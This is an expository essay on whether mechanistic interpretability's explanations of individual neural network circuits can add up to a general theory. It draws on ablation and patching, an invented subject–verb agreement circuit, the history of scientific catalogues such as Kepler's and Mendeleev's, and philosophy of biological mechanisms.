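# Whether explanations of particular neural networks add up to a general theory

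## Circuits, explanations and what would count as a theory

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain trained neural networks by finding the parts that carry out particular computations, and check their explanations by interfering with those parts. The field took its present shape around 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described neurons in an image-recognition network that respond to curves and traced how the network assembles them from simpler detectors of lines and curves. Researchers have since explained how other networks add numbers on a clock face, close a quotation or continue a repeated phrase. Most of these explanations concern a single network. Researchers disagree about whether they add up to a general theory of neural networks or only a long catalogue, and the answer affects how much anyone can know about a network before examining its parts.

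### Networks, training and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple steps. It takes in numbers that stand for an image or a piece of text and passes them through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The multipliers are called weights, and after training they stay the same for every input. The values the layers compute are called activations, and they change with the input. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with a single activation.

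Nobody picks the weights by hand. Developers choose the architecture (the arrangement of layers), a dataset, a measure of error called the loss, and a rule for updating the weights, which start out random. The basic update rule is gradient descent:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\nabla L$ for the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each update moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

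*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not missing data. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this as a strange situation for a science. Networks are grown rather than built, and a researcher can know every number in a network without being able to explain its behavior, because a list of weights doesn't answer a "why" question, as an explanation must.

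Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) for each token. The vector begins as a fixed code for the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it.

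Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. One set of weights determines which tokens a head draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. An MLP layer contains neurons and processes each position separately, combining the information that has arrived there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

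### A small circuit and two ways to test it

A hypothetical transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer receives the text "The keys to the cabinet" and has to predict whether "is" or "are" comes next. The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so the network has to use the earlier subject, "keys", to predict the correct verb.

Suppose that a head, H, attends from "cabinet" back to the subject and writes a value $s$ into the residual stream at "cabinet". The value is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. "Is" starts with a score of 2 and "are" with 0. A neuron, N, reads $s$ and adds $4s$ to the score for "are". With "keys" as the subject, "are" has the higher score, 4 to 2, and with "key", "is" does, 2 to 0.

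The plural subject is a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents internally. The network represents it as a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed pattern across the numbers in the vector that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for the property of the input and for the network's internal representation of it.

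H and N, together with the connections that join them to the input and the output, form a *circuit*, which is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents a network as a graph $G = (V, E)$ of nodes and weighted edges, and a circuit as a subgraph $C = (V_C, E_C)$ with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$.

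*Ablation* removes a component's output to see what changes. One version sets the output to zero, and another sets it to its average over many inputs. If 30 percent of subjects are plural, the average of $s$ is 0.3. With $s$ set to that average, N adds only 1.2 to "are" and the network always answers "is". That is right for "key" and wrong for "keys", which suggests that the network needs H for plural subjects. Zero would be a bad choice here because it means "singular" in this network, so it would add a false signal instead of removing one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard the average as slightly more principled, since there is no particular reason to treat zero as neutral.

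*Patching* replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. For example, we can run the network on "The key to the cabinet", save H's output, and substitute it when we run the network on "The keys to the cabinet". The answer flips from "are" to "is", so H's usual output was necessary for the right answer. Patching from "keys" into "key" flips the answer from "is" to "are", so H's output on "keys" is also sufficient to produce the plural answer.

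The two directions can give different results. Suppose a second head carried the same signal and N needed only one of the two. Then spoiling H alone would change nothing, and a researcher who ran only that experiment would conclude that H was irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used. A researcher who swaps "key" for "keys" learns nothing about how the network treats "The key and the cabinet", which takes a plural verb although both nouns are singular.

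Real circuits this tidy are rare, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) produced some in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In one of these models, a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the type to where the string ends. Across the tasks they studied, setting everything outside the circuit to its average value left performance intact, while removing the few nodes inside it severely damaged performance.

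Ordinary networks are much harder to analyze. Gao and colleagues needed circuits roughly 16 times larger for the same tasks in a comparable model without the restriction on its weights. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), part of the difficulty is that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so the architecture's components are not reliable units of explanation.

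### Three separate questions

Ablation and patching directly address what a particular network does, and a good answer is worth having even if it applies to no other network. Philosophers call such an answer a mechanistic explanation, an account of how organized parts and their activities produce a phenomenon. Williams and colleagues think these explanations are valuable mainly because they show where to intervene. For example, someone who knows about H and N knows what to change to make the invented network get its verbs wrong.

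*Do other networks do the same?* Studying one network, however carefully, cannot answer this question. It also isn't obvious what "the same" means. A second network, trained from different random weights, might have a head in another layer that performs H's function, or might split that function between two heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond: they perform the same function, sit in similar positions, form at similar points in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of weight space.

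Trott examined heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of language models released together with snapshots from their training. The study covered four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights, roughly), with nine random starts for each size. The heads appeared at about the same time in nearly all the models, around 1,000 steps into training, but the layer in which they appeared varied a good deal. The claim that Pythia models "share" these heads is therefore well supported for timing but poorly supported for location. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show whether they play the same part in the models' predictions.

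There is some evidence of correspondence in larger models too. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) presents a method for predicting a circuit in a larger model from the corresponding circuit in a smaller one. The method worked best when the size gap was small, such as from the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and less well over larger gaps and in another family, Qwen 2.5.

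Someone could find H's counterpart in a thousand networks and still not know why training produces it. Simon and colleagues observe that interpretability research has mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and that much work remains on how and why they form. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) confirms that most of this research still treats a trained model as static.

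How a mechanism developed can also affect how useful a description of it is. Some researchers had hoped to understand networks through neurons that respond selectively to one class of input. Later work, which *Position* (2026) cites in its case for studying training, showed that this selectivity was left over from early training and was a poor guide to how a well-performing network works. Describing the neurons as selective was accurate but did not explain why the network had them.

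### Four tests of a theory

Philosophers of science disagree about what a theory is, and the word can mean anything from a hunch to a set of equations. Here, a claim about neural networks counts as theory to the extent that it passes four tests.

1. *It covers systems that nobody has examined yet.* A true summary of past cases isn't enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use a standard contrast from philosophy: that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure is a law, whereas that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald is, if true, a coincidence. A regularity across the Pythia models could be closer to the school board than it looks, since those models share a design and a training dataset.

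2. *It predicts what researchers will find there, before they look.* Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate an explanation's accuracy, $P(x_T \mid E)$, from its fruitfulness, $P(x_I \mid E)$. The first is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the data it was made to fit, and the second is the probability it gives to data that were unavailable at the time. Only the second counts here, and the prediction has to be definite enough to turn out wrong.

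3. *It explains why the result arises.* For a trained network, the explanation has to start from what the developers supplied: the architecture, the data, the task and the update rule.

4. *It marks out where it fails.* Simon and colleagues ask for this under the heading of humility, on the grounds that every branch of physical science has a range outside which it breaks down. Without a stated boundary, a defender can wave away each counterexample as a special case.

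A claim may pass some of these and not others. Kepler's laws predicted the positions of planets long before Newton's mechanics explained them. Among circuits, Gao and colleagues provide a borderline case. One of their models computes how deeply a list of brackets is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that the signal would fade as a list got longer, causing the model to choose the wrong closing bracket, and it did. Longer lists also caused this error in similarly capable models trained without the restriction on weights. This was a real prediction, and it held beyond the network it was based on. But it concerned errors in behavior, not which circuit a new model would contain, and there was no general principle for working out in advance which other models it would apply to.

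That gap is typical of circuit explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate them highly for identifying causes and being open to refutation, but poorly for lawfulness, because there are often no general principles about which circuits a network is likely to contain.

The four tests are less demanding than the standards Simon and colleagues set for learning mechanics, their name for the theory of training they expect to emerge. They also want that theory to be mathematical, comprehensive, intuitive and useful. Requiring every theory to be mathematical would rule out too much by definition. Darwin's account of natural selection contained no equations, and a theory of circuits might resemble it more than it resembles mechanics.

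The invented circuit for "is" and "are" shows what the tests demand in practice. Here are three claims about it, the last two as fictional as the circuit itself:

- A description: "In this network, head H carries the number of the subject to the last word, and neuron N turns it into a preference for 'are'."
- A generalization: "Transformers trained on English text contain a head that carries the number of the subject to the word before the verb."
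- A theory: "Gradient descent produces such a head in any transformer whose training text often puts other nouns between subject and verb, because copying the subject's number then lowers the loss more than relying on the nearest noun does; the rule fails for models with too few heads to spare one."

The generalization covers new networks and predicts something about them, so it passes half the tests. But if the next transformer lacked the head, the generalization wouldn't help explain why. With the theory, a researcher would know to check the training text and the number of heads.

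One view is that explanations of particular networks can add up to a general theory because different networks learn similar features and circuits, as Olah and colleagues suspected. Enough careful case studies would then fill in something like a periodic table. The opposite view is that case studies cannot add up to a theory, because general laws will come from the mathematics of training, and those laws will have to explain the circuits researchers describe, among other things.

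## Natural history as a stage of science

Natural history is the usual name for the phase of a science in which researchers collect, describe and classify cases before they have a theory that explains them. Chemists spent decades isolating elements and measuring their weights before Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 63 known ones in his periodic table in 1869, and more than forty years passed before anyone could explain why the arrangement worked. If neural network circuits can eventually be organized in a similar way, a long list of separate findings might be a normal early phase and not a sign of failure.

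### Northrop's stages

In *The Logic of the Sciences and the Humanities* (1947), the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop described natural history as the second of three stages of inquiry. The researcher first analyzes a problem until it is clear which facts bear on it. In the natural history stage, the researcher observes, describes and sorts those facts. In the third stage, deductive theory, the researcher postulates things that nobody observes directly, derives consequences and checks them. Northrop thought that people who skip the natural history stage mostly produce dogmatic and worthless theories.

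A science needs a new kind of concept to move beyond natural history. Northrop distinguished concepts by intuition, which refer to something a person directly senses, such as the color yellow, from concepts by postulation, which get their meaning from a theory. "Yellow" can also mean light with a wavelength of about 580 nanometers, and nobody learns that meaning by looking at yellow things. Listing more of them therefore won't produce a wave theory of light, because someone has to introduce the concept of a wave.

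Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, also expected disciplines to move from description to explanation. According to *To what do psychiatric diagnoses refer?*, he predicted that psychiatrists would gradually replace symptom-based classifications with more theoretical ones. Charles Sanders Peirce, however, suggested in a 1908 manuscript, *Logic*, that an explanatory science tends to become classificatory as similar cases pile up. Astronomers, for example, understand fairly well how stars work and still catalogue them.

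Physicists have been more dismissive of collecting. A remark attributed to Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is usually worded "All science is either physics or stamp collecting." Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2015) found it in none of Rutherford's writings or interviews. The earliest known printed version is a paraphrase in a 1939 book by the physicist J. D. Bernal, published two years after Rutherford's death. A 1952 article credited the line to an unnamed person overheard after one of Rutherford's lectures. Better evidence comes from Patrick Blackett, who worked with Rutherford at Cambridge from 1921 to 1933. Campbell notes in *Quotes By and About Rutherford* that Blackett recalled the full sentence in a November 1954 lecture. Rutherford probably said something of the kind, but the exact wording and year are uncertain.

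Orzel, writing for the American Physical Society, replies that stamp collecting is an essential step toward deeper understanding, and cites Charles Darwin as the best example. Darwin did collect a great deal, but so did many naturalists who never came up with a theory. His theory must therefore have required more than collecting.

### What turned three catalogues into theories

The Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus published the first edition of *Systema Naturae* in 1735. He placed species in genera, genera in orders and orders in classes, so that every group was part of a larger one. As a shortcut, he classified plants mostly by counting their stamens and pistils, the male and female parts of the flower, which put some very different plants together. Later naturalists compared many characteristics at once and still found groups within groups. Most of them saw this pattern without believing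 in evolution.

Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained the pattern by describing a process that would produce it. If species descend from common ancestors, and lineages keep splitting and growing apart, then each split leaves a smaller group inside an older one. Darwin argued that lineages change through natural selection, because individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the differences, and individuals better suited to their surroundings leave more offspring. He also had evidence for this process from outside the catalogue, since pigeon breeders had changed their birds drastically by choosing which ones to mate.

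*Systema Naturae* also sorted minerals into classes, orders and genera. Stones don't descend from ancestral stones, though, and mineralogists eventually dropped the scheme in favor of chemical composition and crystal structure. Linnaeus had been just as systematic about minerals as about animals, but he had no way of knowing that his nested groups reflected common descent in animals and nothing comparable in minerals.

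In astronomy the step from catalogue to theory came in two parts. Tycho Brahe spent some twenty years measuring the positions of planets with the naked eye, often to within about two arcminutes, a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon. Johannes Kepler took over the records after Brahe died in 1601 and tried to fit a circular orbit to Mars. One of his most careful attempts was off by eight arcminutes. With older observations he could have blamed the data, but Brahe's were too good for that, so Kepler gave up the circle and published an elliptical orbit in 1609. Ten years later he added a rule connecting all the planets. If $T$ is the time a planet takes to go around the Sun and $r$ is its average distance from the Sun, then

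$$T^2 = k r^3$$

with the same $k$ for every planet. If we measure time in years and distance in multiples of the Earth's distance, $k$ is 1. Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to go around, and both $5.20^3$ and $11.86^2$ come to about 141.

Kepler had compressed the catalogue into a few rules, but he had no good explanation of why they held. Isaac Newton provided one in 1687. The simplest case is a circular orbit, in which a planet moves at speed $v = 2\pi r/T$ and accelerates toward the Sun at $v^2/r$. Putting in Kepler's rule for $T^2$ gives

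$$a = \frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2} = \frac{4\pi^2}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{r^2}$$

so the pull toward the Sun weakens with the square of the distance. Newton then tested the same rule closer to home. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the center of the Earth as a stone on the ground is, so it should accelerate toward the Earth about 3,600 times more slowly than a falling stone, and it does. Newton's theory also implied that Kepler's rules were only approximate, because the planets pull on one another as well. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune by working out what could be disturbing the orbit of Uranus.

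Mendeleev made successful predictions from his table without any such theory. He ordered the elements mainly by atomic weight, saw that similar chemical properties recurred, and left gaps where no known element fitted. For the gap below silicon, he predicted an element with an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimeter. Germanium, which Clemens Winkler discovered in 1886, has an atomic weight of 72.6 and a density of 5.3.

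Some elements didn't fit the order by weight. Tellurium is heavier than iodine, but its chemistry puts it before iodine in the table. Mendeleev suspected that chemists had weighed tellurium wrongly, but their measurement was right. In 1913 Henry Moseley, working in Rutherford's laboratory in Manchester, measured the X-rays that different elements emit. The square root of the X-ray frequency rose in nearly equal steps from one element to the next, so Moseley could give each element a whole number, its atomic number, which is the electric charge of its nucleus. Tellurium's is 52 and iodine's is 53, so the chemists had put them in the right order, which depends on atomic number and only roughly follows weight. The chemists' table had also given physicists an important problem, which was to explain why chemical properties recur. Quantum theory did so in the 1920s by showing that electrons fill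 a series of shells around the nucleus and that elements with similar outer shells behave alike.

### Whether anyone can collect without a theory

Karl Popper denied that science could start with pure observation. He liked to describe a lecture in Vienna where he told physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Northrop could have accepted Popper's point, since in his account the collecting starts only after somebody has analyzed a problem.

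Norwood Russell Hanson went further in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), arguing that theory affects what people see as well as where they look. He imagined Kepler and Brahe on a hill at dawn. Brahe, who believes that the Earth stands still, sees the Sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary Sun. Hanson thought that in an important sense they don't see the same thing. Even if he was right, they would have recorded the same angle at the same time, which is why Kepler could use Brahe's records to support a system that Brahe rejected. Measuring the angle requires some theory, such as an account of how air bends light, but not a view on whether the Earth moves.

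Hanson's worry applies more to classification than to measurement, because someone has to decide which differences count. The naturalist Buffon, a contemporary of Linnaeus, already saw this problem. *The vegetal model* recounts that he thought working up from particulars to general groupings was the only way to study nature, but that it also leads naturalists astray. Eighteenth-century physicians who catalogued mental disorders drew on a good deal of philosophy. Van den Berg (2023), in *The essentialism of early modern psychiatric nosology*, traces part of their approach to the logic and metaphysics of Christian Wolff. Such choices can last, because later researchers study what the catalogue lists. *A new conception and subsequent taxonomy of clinical psychological problems* makes this argument about clinical psychology today.

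Biochemistry textbooks of the 1920s listed two kinds of nucleic acid, "animal" and "vegetal", as Brachet recalled in *Rewriting the Book on Nucleic Acids*. The typical animal kind came from the thymus gland and was what we now call DNA, and the typical plant kind came from yeast and was RNA. The two do contain different sugars, but it was a mistake to sort them by organism, because plant and animal cells contain both. A biochemist who relied on this classification had little reason to look for RNA in an animal cell or to ask what it did there. People who catalogue a neural network's circuits neuron by neuron run a similar risk, since neurons may be the wrong units.

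### Experiments with no theory to test

Jean Brachet, the Belgian embryologist who later described those textbooks, also did the most to overturn them. *Localizing tymonucleic acid and zymonucleic acid within the cell* credits him as the first to point out that both acids occur in the same type of cell. He had no rival theory when he started. Burian, in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, presents the work as exploratory experimentation, in which a researcher investigates something systematically without testing a hypothesis.

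Brachet's main tool was an enzyme that breaks down RNA but not DNA. By 1940 he was taking successive thin slices of the same tissue, treating some with the enzyme, and staining them all. Whatever took up the stain only in the untreated slices was RNA. He used this method to follow RNA and DNA through the development of many kinds of embryo. The amount of RNA fell as the amount of DNA rose, so he guessed, wrongly, that cells make DNA out of RNA. He kept tracking where the two substances were, and by 1952 he had strong evidence that DNA occurs only in the nucleus, that most RNA lies outside it, and that cells need plenty of RNA to make much protein. The useful division was between parts of the cell rather than between plants and animals. Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

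As Popper's side could point out, Brachet relied on theory all the time, for instance about what the enzyme does. But he had no theory of what nucleic acids are for, which is what he was trying to find out. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, defines exploratory experimentation in this limited way, as experimentation that specific theories don't drive. Researchers typically turn to it when they have no theory of a subject, or even no concepts for describing it.

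The second situation is worse. Steinle's main example begins in July 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current affects a compass needle. Researchers across Europe repeated the experiment easily, but they had trouble saying what had happened. The needle didn't simply move toward the wire or away from it, and attraction and repulsion were the only terms they had for such forces. *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (Steinle, 2016) describes how a report on a battery, a wire and a needle could take half a page, with compass directions for where everything stood. Because researchers lacked the words to generalize the result, each description applied only to its own experiment.

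André-Marie Ampère in Paris and Michael Faraday in London both got out of this difficulty by varying the experimental arrangement and looking for regularities and ways to express them. Gooding (1986), in *How Scientists Reach Agreement about New Observations*, calls the provisional interpretations that experimenters share at this stage "construals". They let people discuss a new phenomenon before anyone has settled concepts for it. Ampère settled on attraction and repulsion after all, but between tiny elements of current. Faraday settled on lines of force that fill the space around wires and magnets. The two sets of concepts were incompatible, but both supported serious theories, and physicists were still arguing over the two approaches in the second half of the nineteenth century. Exploration can therefore supply the concepts a theory needs, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone will arrive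 at the same ones.

It also means that Northrop's order is too neat, because Brachet was revising the catalogue's headings while he filled it in. William Whewell had objected to this kind of scheme long before. In *Novum organon renovatum*, he argued that clarifying ideas is part of induction throughout, not something a science finishes before positive knowledge begins.

### When to expect a theory

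Linnaeus, Brahe and Mendeleev are famous partly because their catalogues contributed to later theories, so they are a biased sample. The philosopher Joseph Pitt makes a similar objection to case studies in general. He argues that a writer who picks cases to illustrate a thesis will find ones that fit, and that a handful of cases can't support a generalization about science however they are picked. Burian replies that cases can still teach us how scientists solved particular problems, as long as we don't treat them as proof of a universal rule. The conditions below are therefore only what helped in these cases, and not every case met all of them.

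1. People with rival theories can use the entries. Brahe's angles pass, and so do Mendeleev's atomic weights. A quick check is to ask whether somebody who rejects the collector's views would have recorded the same thing.

2. The collectors know how large their errors are, and the errors are smaller than the disagreements between rival explanations. Eight arcminutes mattered to Kepler only because Brahe's measurements were more accurate than that. Linnaeus had nothing comparable.

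3. Sorting the cases by different properties gives roughly the same groups. Naturalists who compared skeletons and naturalists who compared embryos drew broadly similar groups of animals. Minerals sorted by color and minerals sorted by composition come out quite differently.

4. The arrangement has definite gaps or misfits. Chemists could have searched for Mendeleev's missing element and found one with a density of 9, which would have counted against the table. A catalogue with room for any new entry can't run into this kind of trouble, and it can't earn this kind of support either.

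5. Somebody finds a cause that would produce the pattern, and has evidence for it from outside the catalogue, as Darwin had from pigeon breeders, Newton from falling stones and Moseley from X-rays. There is no telling how long this will take. Kepler's rule about periods and distances was 68 years old when Newton explained it.

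## How biology generalizes from one mechanism to many

Biologists have few universal laws like Newton's law of gravitation, but they routinely apply what they learn from one species to others. For example, neuroscientists worked out how nerve impulses arise by studying squid, and the account also holds in outline for humans. Since the 1990s, philosophers known as the new mechanists have argued that biologists can do this because they generalize about mechanisms instead of looking for laws. Researchers who explain neural networks by their circuits work in a similar way and also need to know when a mechanism found in one case will turn up in another.

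### Mechanisms, sketches and schemas

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the earliest clear statement of this view was William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993). The book describes how biologists break down what a system does into simpler operations (decomposition) and then look for the parts that carry out each operation (localization).

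*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. When one nerve cell signals another, the entities include the two cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors, and the activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. An explanation has to cover the activities as well as the entities, because a list of entities doesn't explain how one stage leads to the next.

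In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver added a test of whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Researchers should be able to change the behavior by interfering with the part, and to change the part by triggering the behavior. For example, a rat with a damaged hippocampus gets lost in a maze, and cells in a healthy rat's hippocampus fire as it runs through one. In neural networks, ablation and patching are the equivalent of damaging the hippocampus.

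Biologists usually want to explain more than one cell or one rat. Machamer and colleagues therefore introduce the *mechanism schema*, an abstract description of a type of mechanism that a biologist can fill in with particular parts and activities. A *mechanism sketch* has gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill.

Their main example is protein synthesis, which biologists understood only in outline in the early 1950s. A 1953 diagram by the biochemist Paul Zamecnik showed where a cell gets the energy to join amino acids into a protein, but it didn't show how the cell puts them in the right order. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA does this with holes of different shapes, each fitting one type of amino acid. But most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, the structures where it assembles proteins, and ribosomal RNA soon turned out to be very similar in species with very different DNA, so it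 was unlikely to have enough different holes to account for all their different proteins. Biologists eventually explained the ordering with two other kinds of RNA.

Biologists arrived at the schema DNA → RNA → protein. A cell copies a gene into messenger RNA, and a ribosome moves along the copy three letters at a time. At each triplet, a transfer RNA with matching letters delivers an amino acid, which the ribosome adds to the chain. For instance, the letters AUG GCC AAA give methionine, alanine and lysine. A biologist can apply the same schema to another gene and predict the order of amino acids in its protein, even if nobody has isolated that protein.

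Different organisms and viruses fill in the blanks differently:

| | *E. coli*, a bacterium | Human cell (genes in the nucleus) | HIV | Poliovirus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic material | DNA | DNA | RNA, which an enzyme copies into DNA | RNA |
| Messenger RNA | A copy of the gene, usually ready to use | A copy that the cell edits and then exports from the nucleus | A copy that the host cell makes from the viral DNA | The viral RNA itself |
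| When ribosomes start work | While the copying is still going on | After the copy leaves the nucleus | After the copy leaves the nucleus | Soon after the virus enters the cell |

Some viruses don't follow the usual schema, DNA → RNA → protein. Machamer and colleagues write the schema for some RNA viruses as RNA → protein, and the one for retroviruses such as HIV as RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. These schemas are just as abstract as the usual one but apply to far fewer cases, so the amount of detail in a description doesn't determine how many cases it covers.

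The usual schema does well on two of the tests for a theory, since it covers organisms nobody has examined and supports definite predictions about them. But the diagram does not show where the schema fails, so biologists had to discover the exceptions by studying viruses.

### Explaining without universal laws

Machamer and colleagues think universal laws have few applications in molecular biology and neurobiology. Ohm's law describes part of what happens when neurons signal, but there is no law of how proteins bind to DNA. They argue that a mechanism can serve the same purpose as a law, and that a further law behind the mechanism would add nothing. For example, someone who understands protein synthesis can say how a protein would differ if one letter of its gene were different, as long as everything else worked as usual.

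Beatty (1995) argues in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* that such laws are missing because any generalization about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes a contingent outcome of evolution. For example, most oxygen-using organisms get energy from food through the Krebs cycle, a series of eight reactions. Chemistry guarantees these reactions given the right enzymes and temperatures, but organisms have those enzymes because of their evolutionary history, and some can bypass two of the steps.

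Beatty distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of contingency. In the weaker form, circumstances change, so a trait that natural selection once made common can become rare. In the stronger form, evolution can lead to different outcomes from the same starting point under the same selection pressures, because mutations are random and several solutions may work equally well. For example, under Bergmann's rule, populations of a warm-blooded species that live in colder climates tend to have larger bodies, which lose heat more slowly. The rule has many exceptions, because thicker fur or burrowing also conserves heat.

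One way to rescue biological laws is to write the history into them. If $I$ stands for all the conditions that made "if $P$, then $Q$" true, then

$$I \rightarrow (P \rightarrow Q)$$

should hold everywhere, even where $I$ is absent. Sober (1997), who suggested this, agrees with Beatty that evolution has no empirical laws but rejects his reasons. Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, finds no logical error in the formula but objects that it hides what matters, because $I$ is a single letter for a complicated and unstable set of circumstances. The laws of physics depend on conditions too. Fourier's law of heat conduction, for instance, presupposes a universe that isn't all at the same temperature. The difference is that this condition has held since shortly after the Big Bang and is extremely unlikely to change soon.

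Mitchell treats contingency as a matter of degree, since generalizations differ in how stable their conditions are and in how strongly those conditions determine the result. She prefers to ask how widely a generalization applies, rather than whether it counts as a law, and answering that requires knowing the conditions under which it has held so far. Whether biology has laws is still disputed. Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, argues that it does, specifically statistical ones, and that Beatty's most basic commitments allow for them.

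Mitchell's question is more useful for neural networks. A rule could be true of every transformer ever trained and still be unstable, since engineers might switch to a different architecture next year.

### How much detail to leave out

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies his critics' charge that he thinks more detail always improves an explanation, and he accepts that a complete explanation would often be too unwieldy to use. With David Kaplan, he has since defended the narrower claim that more *relevant* details are better. Kohar, in *mechanistic explanatory texts*, quotes their standard for completeness, which is that an account of why $P$ happened rather than $P'$ should cover all and only the factors relevant to that difference. For example, an explanation of why a neuron fired rather than staying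 silent needs to include the channels that let sodium in, while an explanation of why it fired faster than its neighbor may also need to include how many channels each cell has.

Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, see more value in leaving out detail. When a mechanism's behavior depends mainly on which parts affect which others, a biologist can ignore what the parts are and use graph theory to work out how a mechanism with those connections will behave. Their example is network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in biological networks. In a simpler case, the level of a substance that slows its own production tends to settle, whether the substance is a protein or a hormone.

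Philosophers disagree about whether a model that omits structure can be a finished explanation. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse without knowing what structures let the ions through the membrane. Some mechanists therefore regard their model as an incomplete sketch. In a passage that Kohar quotes, Levy objects that this view leaves no category for models that omit structure on purpose.

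The two views are easier to combine for generalizing than this suggests. Craver and Kaplan's standard helps a researcher decide which details can be left out without affecting the answer to a particular question. An explanation that keeps only the connections may cover very different systems, but only those that have the connections, and someone still has to find out which ones do. For example, the schema RNA → protein has as little detail as a schema can have, but it fails for every bacterium.

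### What makes it safe to extrapolate

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes how a mechanism works from how it came about. Knowing how a mechanism works in one animal isn't enough to tell which other animals have it, but knowing how it came about can help.

Common descent is the best guide to whether a mechanism found in one organism also occurs in others. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code to match triplets of nucleotides with amino acids, because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Francis Crick called the code a frozen accident. It may have started by chance, but once it was in place, any change would have altered many proteins at once, almost certainly for the worse. So a biologist who finds a new bacterium can reasonably start by assuming it uses the standard code, though there are exceptions. In human mitochondria, for example, the triplet AUA codes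 for methionine instead of isoleucine.

Similar selection pressures are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because selection can make it likely that some mechanism does the job without determining which one. Octopuses and humans evolved their eyes separately, and both have a lens that focuses light on a retina. But the nerve fibers run in front of the retina in humans, leaving a blind spot where they exit, and behind it in octopuses. Beatty makes a similar point with Darwin's study of orchids. The species had a common ancestor and all needed insects to cross-fertilize them, yet different parts of the flower evolved to attract or trap the insects.

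Even closely related species can differ in a crucial step. Aflatoxin, a poison from molds that grow on peanuts and maize, readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, so toxicologists need to know which animal is the better model for humans. They could find out by studying the whole process in humans, but then they wouldn't need the animals. Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). He proposes comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the mechanism in the animal and then compare it with humans only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. Checking a late stage often helps, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there unless another route bypasses it. In all three species the liver turns aflatoxin into a reactive substance, but mice neutralize that substance much more effectively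 than rats or humans do, so the rat is the better model.

Researchers could use the same shortcut on networks. In the invented circuit for "is" and "are", head H writes the subject's number into the residual stream at the last word. To see whether another network works similarly, a researcher could first patch the residual stream at that position. If the signal is there and affects the verb, the two networks match at that stage, even if different heads put it there.

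It is less clear what takes the place of descent. Two networks that start from separate random weights have no common ancestor. A model and its fine-tuned copies do, so a circuit found in the original is a reasonable first guess for the copies. In other cases researchers have to rely on similarities in training:

- Shared data may contain the same patterns for networks to exploit.
- A shared architecture limits which computations are easy to build.
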